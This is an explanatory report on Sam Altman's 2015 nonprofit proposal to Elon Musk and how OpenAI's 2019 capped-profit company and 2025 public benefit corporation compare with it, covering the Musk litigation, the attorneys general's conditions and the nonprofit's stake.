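# Sam Altman's 2015 Nonprofit Proposal to Elon Musk and OpenAI's Later For-Profit Restructurings

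## What Altman proposed to Musk in 2015

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, grew out of a plan that Sam Altman emailed to Elon Musk in May and June 2015. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and researchers' financial gains would not depend on what they built. OpenAI opened as a nonprofit that December, but in 2019 it set up a company that let investors and staff earn profits up to a cap. Since October 2025, a public benefit corporation has run the business. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024 over its shift toward a for-profit structure, and most of what the public knows about the original plan comes from that litigation.

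### Altman, Musk and the fear of Google

In 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that funds and advises startups in return for a share in them. Musk ran the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. Both had publicly warned about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI later defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

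Musk's lawyers described his fear of Google in *Musk v. Altman* (2024), the complaint they filed in a San Francisco court that February. In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, impressed on Musk how dangerous advanced AI could be. A year later Musk quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought that machines replacing people would be the next stage of evolution. When Musk learned that Google meant to buy DeepMind, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried and failed to raise the money to buy it themselves. Google's purchase became public in January 2014. Musk believed that a closed, profit-seeking company with AGI could hide how the system worked and that nobody would be able to compete with it.

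This is a litigant's account, written a decade later, but Musk's emails from the time support it. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". There is less evidence of Altman's worries. In 2014 he complained that the best companies working on AGI were "very secretive about it", and in March 2015 he asked Musk to help draft an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. In later filings Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had only feigned these worries to win a backer. Altman had published them before he approached Musk about the letter, which counts against the allegation, though he could have sincerely held these worries and still used them to win Musk's backing.

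### The email of 25 May

Altman sent one email about the project in May, a six-sentence message that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* gives in full from the court file. He wrote that he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He concluded that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". But a rival to Google improves matters only if it would handle AGI better and the added competition does not push everyone to hurry. Altman did not address either condition, and he hardly needed to with Musk, who already distrusted Google.

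He then asked whether YC should "start a Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the wartime American programme that gathered leading physicists to build the atomic bomb. Altman thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so people in the field. He briefly suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

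These two promises conflict because people who join a startup usually get shares that become valuable if the company succeeds, and a nonprofit has no shares to give. Altman did not solve this problem in May. Four years later, OpenAI used almost the same words, "startup-like equity", to explain why it was creating the capped-profit company.

The last sentence was about government: the project would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". Musk answered two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

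### The terms of 24 June

A month later Altman sent Musk another email with a plan in five numbered points, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces. The mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", which Altman called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Brockman explained the reasoning to Musk the following March, saying that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Safety was to be "a first-class requirement". The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View.

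Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". The copy released in 2024 has three of the five names blacked out, but *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) lists them from the trial exhibit: Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The other two were Musk and Altman. All five were wealthy technology founders. Altman gave the public no seat and set no rule for how the five would vote or who could replace them.

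Altman now had an answer to the pay problem he had left open in May. Researchers would receive a competitive salary and equity in YC, which would give them a large financial upside "uncorrelated to what they build". YC holds stakes in many startups, so its equity gains value when those companies do well, whatever happens at the AI lab. A researcher with YC equity could get rich without having a reason to rush out a dangerous system or sell it. Altman expected this to remove "some of the conflict" between private gain and the lab's purpose. The plan also reversed the approach in his May email, which had used the phrase "if it works" to tie the staff's reward to the project's success.

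Altman proposed that the founders at some point hire someone to run the team, and thought that person "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". He gave no reason, but he seems to have wanted to separate the person whose job was to build the system from the people who would decide what to do with it. He left open-sourcing, which means publishing software for anyone to use and change, as "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't".

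Altman also hoped Musk would visit about once a month, or at least support the lab in public, because his name would help with recruiting. He proposed waiting until the lab was under way to release the letter on regulation, and leaving off Musk's signature if Musk preferred. This was more tactical than Altman's promise in May to support all regulation aggressively.

Musk replied that night: "Agree on all". Altman's email included no budget, named no donor and did not address whether the foundation might one day own a company. Musk's lawyers have given two dates for his promise of money. The federal complaint of August 2024, also titled *Musk v. Altman* (2024), placed it in November 2015, and the *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed three months later, moved it back to June 2015.

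### What changed before the launch

The plan changed over the autumn. In October, according to Field, Altman suggested a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He and Musk would be the first two members, with room for three more. Musk answered that governance was critical and that he was unwilling to pay for a project that might head in "the wrong direction". Gates had not yet committed any money.

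On 20 November Altman sent Musk a more formal version. The lab, then called YC AI, would be a Delaware nonprofit. Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on its board and elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk wanted the lab to be independent of YC, and he thought that combining YC stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". Altman had designed that arrangement in June to keep incentives clean, and Musk had accepted it. Musk now proposed "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American corporation with shareholders). He did not say which of the two would own the technology.

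OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. He had, but he does not seem to have held that position for long. Field reports that in another email that month, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a charity under US tax law. He expected the lab to eventually earn more than it spent and to add any surplus to its cash reserves. The exhibit list gives no day for this email, but in it Musk mentions a "great call" with Brockman, who wrote to him on 22 November to follow up on a call. It was therefore probably the later of Musk's two emails, and its proposal matches what the founders went on to do.

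Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

The founders incorporated OpenAI in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Its certificate states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", that its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and that it will seek to open-source technology "when applicable". The same day, Musk sent Altman a draft of the public announcement, which gave the goal of benefiting humanity "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". The version published on 11 December reads "unconstrained by a need to generate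 financial return" and adds that the research is "free from financial obligations"; *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied the text at the time. Musk supplied much of the wording of the promise he later accused OpenAI of breaking. Read literally, the promise means that the lab had no investors to repay. It does not rule out revenue, which Musk had expected a few weeks before. Outsiders read it more broadly. *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (Lashinsky, 2015) described a plan to fund research for non-commercial uses.

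By launch, the governance plan no longer included Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz, and Musk and Altman were co-chairs. The pay scheme was still in place in February 2016, when Brockman told Musk that members of the founding team had a salary of $275,000 and 0.25% of YC's stock, with the option of taking a cash bonus or SpaceX shares instead of the stock.

### What "open" meant

The announcement also said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day. OpenAI's web page now omits "safely", a word that limited the promise of openness from the first day.

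Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, described that limit a few weeks later. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded to his colleagues an email from someone who thought that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

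When OpenAI released the exchange in March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had agreed to keep AGI closed. Musk did agree, for the safety reason Sutskever gave. The exchange contains nothing about secrecy for commercial advantage. An early OpenAI mission statement also distinguished between the two motives, saying that OpenAI would "not keep information private for private benefit", though it expected to withhold some technologies for safety reasons.

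Musk's lawyers nonetheless made a stronger claim about openness than the June email supports. In the February 2024 complaint, *Musk v. Altman*, they alleged that the parties had agreed the lab "would be open-source, balancing only countervailing safety considerations". They quoted Altman's email and Musk's "Agree on all" as evidence, but left out the sentence in which Altman left the question undecided.

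### How the emails became public

That complaint, filed on 29 February 2024, first made both of Altman's emails public. Musk's lawyers quoted most of the May email in the complaint itself and attached the June email as an exhibit. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* printed the June text and credited the lawsuit with its release. The federal complaint of 5 August 2024 repeated the quotations. The amended complaint of 14 November 2024 cited both emails as exhibits to a lawyer's declaration. OpenAI released the January 2016 exchange on 5 March 2024 and the exchange of 20 November 2015 on 13 December 2024. The October email about a Safety Board and Musk's "pure play 501c3" email were among the exhibits at the 2026 trial.

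### The terms of the proposal

Altman's terms in the emails of May and June 2015 come to six:

1. Ownership: a nonprofit foundation owns the technology and uses it for the good of the world.
2. Control: Musk, Gates, Omidyar, Moskovitz and Altman govern, and decide the cases where the good of the world is unclear.
3. Pay: researchers get a competitive salary and YC equity, so that their gains do not depend on what they build. (In May, Altman had offered startup-like pay "if it works".)
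4. Leadership: the person who runs the team probably does not sit on the governing board.
5. Openness: the founders keep discussing what to open-source, with no commitment to publish everything.
6. Regulation: the lab complies with all regulation and actively supports it, and Altman releases the letter to the government once the lab is under way.

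## How the 2019 and 2025 structures compare with the 2015 terms

By January 2018 OpenAI's founders wanted more money than donors were giving them. They considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, until Musk told them on 31 January that it would badly damage OpenAI's credibility. He left the board in February. In March Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and also worked for Musk's companies, emailed him Altman's next idea. Four or five large companies would invest, and if OpenAI built an AGI that made money, each could earn at most 50 times its investment. Zilis thought the companies were willing to invest "just for access reasons", presumably because they wanted to use the technology early. By late April Altman planned to sell equity with a fixed maximum return through what Zilis called a "rather unique subsidiary structure".

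### The capped-profit company

OpenAI announced its subsidiary OpenAI LP on 11 March 2019 and described it as a "capped-profit" company. Legally, it was a limited partnership, in which a general partner has control and limited partners share in the profits. The OpenAI nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners.

Each limited partner agreed in advance with OpenAI on a cap on its returns. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, double the multiple in Altman's 2018 plan. OpenAI called this cap "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Any return above a partner's cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, this excess would be far larger than everything it owed to investors and staff.

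The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the company at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision about paying investors and employees. Three of the eight directors worked for the company: Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, who was now chief executive. One of the outside directors was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the company.

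This arrangement undid the YC equity plan of June 2015, because staff now held stakes in the company that would sell what they built. The cap limited their gains, but below it they earned more if the technology earned more. Altman had also thought in 2015 that whoever ran the team probably should not sit on the governing board, but he now ran the team and sat on the board. The voting rule covered directors' financial stakes but not a chief executive's interest in how the board judged his work.

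Altman had emailed Musk a draft of the announcement five days earlier. In it, OpenAI's leaders said they had considered becoming an ordinary for-profit but "were afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission". Before publication, they cut that sentence and a phrase leaving room for "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing", and published only the hope that they could put off deciding how to make a return until they had created safe AGI.

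Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI later in 2019 and, as Fortune (2019) reported, was to be its preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of AGI. Brockman told the magazine that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its work. OpenAI (2024) later wrote in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that by 2020 it had to show investors that its technology could earn revenue before AGI, so it built its first product.

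The 100-fold cap applied to first-round investors, and Microsoft was not one of them. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor, and in 2021 Altman said the multiple was in "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules to let the first-round cap rise.

### The first plan and its withdrawal

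In a post on 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its board wanted to replace the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation that would issue ordinary shares. In 2019 OpenAI had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. It now needed far more, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The board also objected that the existing structure did not let it directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, a restriction OpenAI had presented as a safeguard in 2019.

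Under this plan the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares and hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would become very rich but lose control of the laboratory. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, later pointed out that the plan didn't explicitly connect this charitable work to AI safety.

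Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned conversion. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

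OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May, in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC and also become a large shareholder in it. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general for the decision to keep it. Like the first plan, the new one removed the caps on investors' returns. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. He seems to have reasoned that a single winner might collect an enormous windfall, which a cap would pass on to the public, while competition would keep any one company's profits smaller.

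### The October 2025 structure

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% at closing, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's share at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. In a statement before the closing, OpenAI had promised the nonprofit more than $100 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032 but lost its exclusive right to provide cloud computing.

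The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a set price. If the share price after 15 years is more than ten times the price at closing, the Foundation gets additional shares, and it gets more of them the higher the price is. OpenAI describes the amount only as "significant". At ten times the closing price, the company would be worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

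Bret Taylor, the board chair, announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the capped system, the nonprofit might not have received much money until OpenAI had a success on the scale of AGI.

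### What the attorneys general required

Both attorneys general agreed, on conditions, not to object. The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. In both states' documents, "sole" applies to appointment but not removal, which leaves open whether other shareholders could also remove a director. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

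Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its major assets, or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move out of the state. The attorney general may hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but has no veto under the memorandum and would have to take any dispute to court.

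Under the 2025 structure, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. On other matters they can weigh profit against the mission, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. The 2019 structure put the Charter first in all of the company's business, so the mission now has absolute priority in fewer decisions. The Foundation's directors still owe their duties to the mission on every question.

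The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. It is the new structure's closest equivalent to the "second key" that Altman suggested to Musk in October 2015. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board. At closing, the Foundation's other seven directors, including Altman, sat on both boards. The Delaware Department of Justice required that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, have no seat on the company's board. The two boards would still overlap heavily, and the California memorandum requires directors who sit on both to take annual training on their duties to each.

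A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board decides who meets that test. The independence requirement replaced the 2019 limit on how many directors could hold stakes. The company must publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.

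The company must also provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, research and models the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Under the proposal in the June 2015 email, the foundation would have owned the technology outright, so it would not have needed a contract to use it.

### Ownership and listing plans in late 2026

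The latest figures for the Foundation's wealth come from a tax filing, described in a New York Times report of 1 December that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. On 31 December 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights, presumably the warrant, to another $26.8 billion in shares. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants during the year.

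The Times still used the October 2025 figure of 26% for the Foundation's stake. OpenAI has sold new shares since then, which will have reduced the Foundation's percentage unless it bought some itself. By November 2026, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at that valuation, but the Foundation's ordinary shares are probably worth somewhat less.

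OpenAI is also preparing to list its shares on a stock market. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted the registration document but had not decided when to list (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying that OpenAI had a lot to do first on safety and alignment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It had also cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped. Public shareholders would not gain the right to appoint directors as long as the Foundation kept its Class N shares and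 their rights.

### What the nonprofit gained and lost with the cap

If an investor put $10 million into the first round in 2019 and the stake grew to $5 billion, under the 100-fold cap the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $5 billion, and the nonprofit would gain only through its own shares. On the day of the launch, TechCrunch used the same $10 million stake to show how high the cap was, since the nonprofit would get nothing from that stake until the investor had received $1 billion.

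According to Lazarus (2026), Khosla Ventures invested $50 million when OpenAI was valued at $1 billion, so a 100-fold cap would have limited its return to $5 billion. By October 2025, OpenAI's valuation had risen about 500-fold. Later share sales diluted early investors, but Khosla's stake had still passed the cap on paper unless dilution had cut its percentage by four-fifths or more. The cap was therefore probably close to costing early investors real money when OpenAI removed it. OpenAI's announcements did not include the rate at which it exchanged capped stakes for ordinary shares.

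Whether the nonprofit gets more under the profit caps or with a 26% stake depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. In a simplified model, the caps total $500 billion, and the nonprofit gets nothing until investors and staff have received that amount. If OpenAI's total value is V billion dollars, the nonprofit then gets V − 500 billion under the caps and 0.26 × V billion with the stake. The two amounts are equal when 0.74 × V = 500, or when V is about 676, and the caps give the nonprofit more above that value.

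| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with caps of $500 billion | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $600 billion | $100 billion | $156 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $750 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

At the closing valuation of about $500 billion, the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, while the caps in this model would have left it with nothing. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026, the caps would have given it more than twice as much as the stake. Both comparisons assume that the caps add up to $500 billion, but the true total is not public. At $1.25 trillion, the nonprofit does better with caps only if they add up to less than $925 billion.

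The model also leaves out the warrant, which would narrow the gap at very high values, and the dilution of the Foundation's stake. It treats a valuation as money paid out, although investors under the 2019 system would have reached their caps only as the company distributed returns. It assumes that OpenAI would be worth the same under either system. OpenAI argued that investors would not provide enough capital without ordinary shares, and if that is right, a capped OpenAI would have been worth less. Even so, the exchange gave the nonprofit more money if OpenAI had moderate success and a much smaller part of the gains if it had the enormous success the founders set out to prepare for.

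### The 2015 terms against the later structures

Of the five people Altman proposed as governors in June 2015, only he was on the board in 2019 and in 2025. The table compares the six terms he proposed with the two structures as OpenAI announced them.

| 2015 term | Capped-profit company, 2019 | OpenAI Group PBC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership:** a foundation owns the technology | The nonprofit controls the company developing the technology and owns all returns above the caps | The Foundation owns 26% of the company at closing, plus a warrant, and has free access to the research and models it reasonably needs |
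| **Control:** Musk, Gates, Omidyar, Moskovitz and Altman decide | The nonprofit's eight directors control the company, and only those without stakes vote on conflicts of interest | The Foundation's eight directors appoint the company's board, and seven of them sit on it at closing |
| **Pay:** salary and YC equity, so that gains do not depend on what researchers build | Staff hold capped stakes in the company, so their gains depend on what they build | Staff hold ordinary shares, so their gains depend on what they build and have no cap |
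| **Leadership:** the person running the team probably stays off the board | Altman is chief executive and a director of the nonprofit | Altman is chief executive and a director of both the Foundation and the company |
| **Openness:** the founders keep discussing what to open-source | No duty to publish, and the company can license its technology | No duty to publish, though Altman wrote in May 2025 that OpenAI wanted to open-source "very capable models" |
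| **Regulation:** comply with all of it and actively support it | No term on regulation, though the company has a policy team | No general promise to support regulation, but specific commitments to two state attorneys general |

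## Whether OpenAI abandoned the 2015 proposal

OpenAI's present structure keeps few of the terms Altman sent Musk in June 2015. Whether OpenAI broke a promise by dropping the rest depends on whom it made the promise to and in which document, and its critics differ on both. Musk relies on the 2015 emails. Former employees rely on the 2018 Charter and on what OpenAI told its staff. A group of law professors, economists and AI researchers relies mainly on the certificate of incorporation.

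### Musk's claim as a donor

Musk argues that Altman offered him a lab whose technology a nonprofit would own for the world, and that he gave money and his name on those terms. He says Altman and Brockman then used what he had paid for to build a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In October 2022, after reading that investors might value OpenAI at $20 billion, Musk texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch". In a reply that OpenAI has published, Altman wrote "I agree this feels bad", reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity in 2019, and said it had seen no other way to raise the capital and still "give the AGI to humanity".

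A claim like this depends on what Altman promised Musk, what Musk relied on when he donated, and when he learned that the plan had changed. The Charter does little to help him. OpenAI published it in April 2018, two months after he left the board, so it may have come too late to form part of any agreement with him, according to the online post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*.

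The public has a separate claim, because a charity owes its duties to the people its purpose serves, and a donor who once favoured a for-profit company cannot waive those duties. State attorneys general enforce them. In April 2025 California's attorney general refused to let Musk sue on the public's behalf, as OpenAI's lawyers noted in a letter to that office in May, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

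### The objection on the public's behalf

On 11 April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the federal court hearing Musk's case to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that most of them had worked on AI safety or policy. The twelve worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024 and had no part in the 2015 emails. *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* (The Decoder) reports that they called the nonprofit structure a critical condition of their involvement and based their argument on the Charter. Lessig wrote that a conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", NBC San Diego reported.

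One of the twelve, Todor Markov, declared that OpenAI had used the Charter as "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff, while the Charter put "no real check" on the company's growth. Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor. But he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues then before her. She did not rule on whether the assertions were true. In the May letter, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the former employees' description of the 2019 structure as a "fundamental safeguard ensuring OpenAI would never stray" from its purpose. The employees had praised that structure to stop OpenAI from dismantling it, but the passage shows that they did not think OpenAI had betrayed its purpose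 by creating the capped-profit company.

Six days after the brief, a larger group published Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, several professors of corporate law and ten former OpenAI employees, five of whom had also joined the brief. They based their argument on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which gives its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission", they wrote. They argued that the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to the purpose in the certificate, so a fair price for the nonprofit's control would not be enough, because no sum could buy it as much influence over AGI as it already had. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for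 safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

They also quoted Altman's email of 25 May 2015 in full, as evidence of what the founders feared. Their argument does not depend on the email. They pointed out in a note that Delaware courts follow the plain text of a certificate and look at outside evidence only when the text is ambiguous.

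The 2015 emails weaken the critics' argument that OpenAI does not exist to build AGI, although later documents support it. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that the mission was to "create the first general AI". The purpose clause that the critics quoted comes from an amended certificate that OpenAI filed in April 2020. The original purpose, which OpenAI (2025) quoted in a court filing, was to fund work on AI technology, from research through to distribution.

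Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, who are scholars of nonprofit law, made a narrower objection in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. They started from state charity law and federal tax law, which apply regardless of what Altman wrote to Musk. They warned that OpenAI's for-profit companies might put profit ahead of the nonprofit's purpose, and concluded that some government authority had to stay alert.

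### OpenAI's reply and the negotiations of 2017

OpenAI replies that only its means have changed, not its purpose. It can point out that Altman never offered Musk a lab without private gain, since his first email proposed "startup-like compensation". But this argument is weakened by Altman's decision a month later to replace that idea with YC equity, so that pay would not depend on the lab's work.

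The need for money is better evidence. In 2017 OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and its performance kept improving as researchers added computing power. Sutskever told Musk on 12 June that the smallest cluster of machines a competitive lab needed had grown 10- to 100-fold. A month later he asked to expand from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. The expansion would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run the chips for a year. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. Donors could have paid for the 5,000 chips, but $10 billion was about a hundred times what the founders had first planned to raise.

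Musk was coming to the same view. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk had said a nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now". On 21 July Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's AI plans and called it "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "Government project", marked "when: ??". On 11 August OpenAI's system beat one of the world's best Dota players, and Musk told the others that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

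They then spent six weeks negotiating over who would control the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold 50 to 60% of the equity. According to OpenAI, he said on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 13 September he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, and at 16 he would appoint a quarter of them. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

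OpenAI's published timeline states that Musk demanded "absolute control" but omits his promise that this control would change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman did not trust that promise. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

These documents damage Musk's claim that a for-profit company was in itself a betrayal, because he had registered one. But they also contain some of his best evidence. Within minutes of the email from Sutskever and Brockman, Musk told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would give no more money until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" and funding their startup for free. Altman replied, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit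 structure!" On 22 September, Zilis reported to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to keep the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee it.

Musk agreed to a nonprofit in 2015, but no surviving email shows him making it a condition of his gifts. In September 2017 he expressly made it a condition, and Altman replied with an assurance. Musk gave little money after that, which weakens his position. OpenAI described his later support as "a few more contributions".

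On 31 January 2018, Brockman emailed Musk about how OpenAI could keep "the moral high ground". The first item on his list was "Try our best to remain a non-profit", because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", so he was promising only to try. He also reported that the people OpenAI had approached had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments".

In the email of 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed Musk on control. Altman had designed the YC equity scheme in 2015 to prevent exactly this kind of influence. The two also had doubts about Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

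Musk had left OpenAI by the time it settled on the capped-profit company, but he knew about the plan. In December 2018 he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". When Altman sent him the draft announcement in March 2019, his only request was that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the company. His silence on everything else counts against him as a donor, but it doesn't affect what OpenAI owed the public.

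OpenAI gave a different answer to the public's claim. In a May 2025 letter, its lawyers responded to a petition from another group of critics, including nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, who accused OpenAI of failing to protect charitable assets. The lawyers said that in 2019 the nonprofit had exchanged certain assets for a capped stake in the company, at a fair value based on an independent valuation, so nothing had left the charity. If the valuation was sound, this is a good answer about the assets transferred in 2019, but it does not address the open letter's argument that no price is adequate for control. The lawyers also compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes Firefox. That comparison is weak because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so there are no outside shareholders whose interests might compete with its mission.

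### What "belongs to the world" meant

Altman wrote in May 2015 that the technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit". He could have meant that the nonprofit would own it or that everyone would share in what it produced. He settled this in June by writing that the foundation would own the technology.

Altman's colleagues soon spoke less precisely. In March 2016 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology but would give away "all the benefits of all of our research". In 2018 he said, about both who owned the technology and where the money went, "We think it belongs to everyone".

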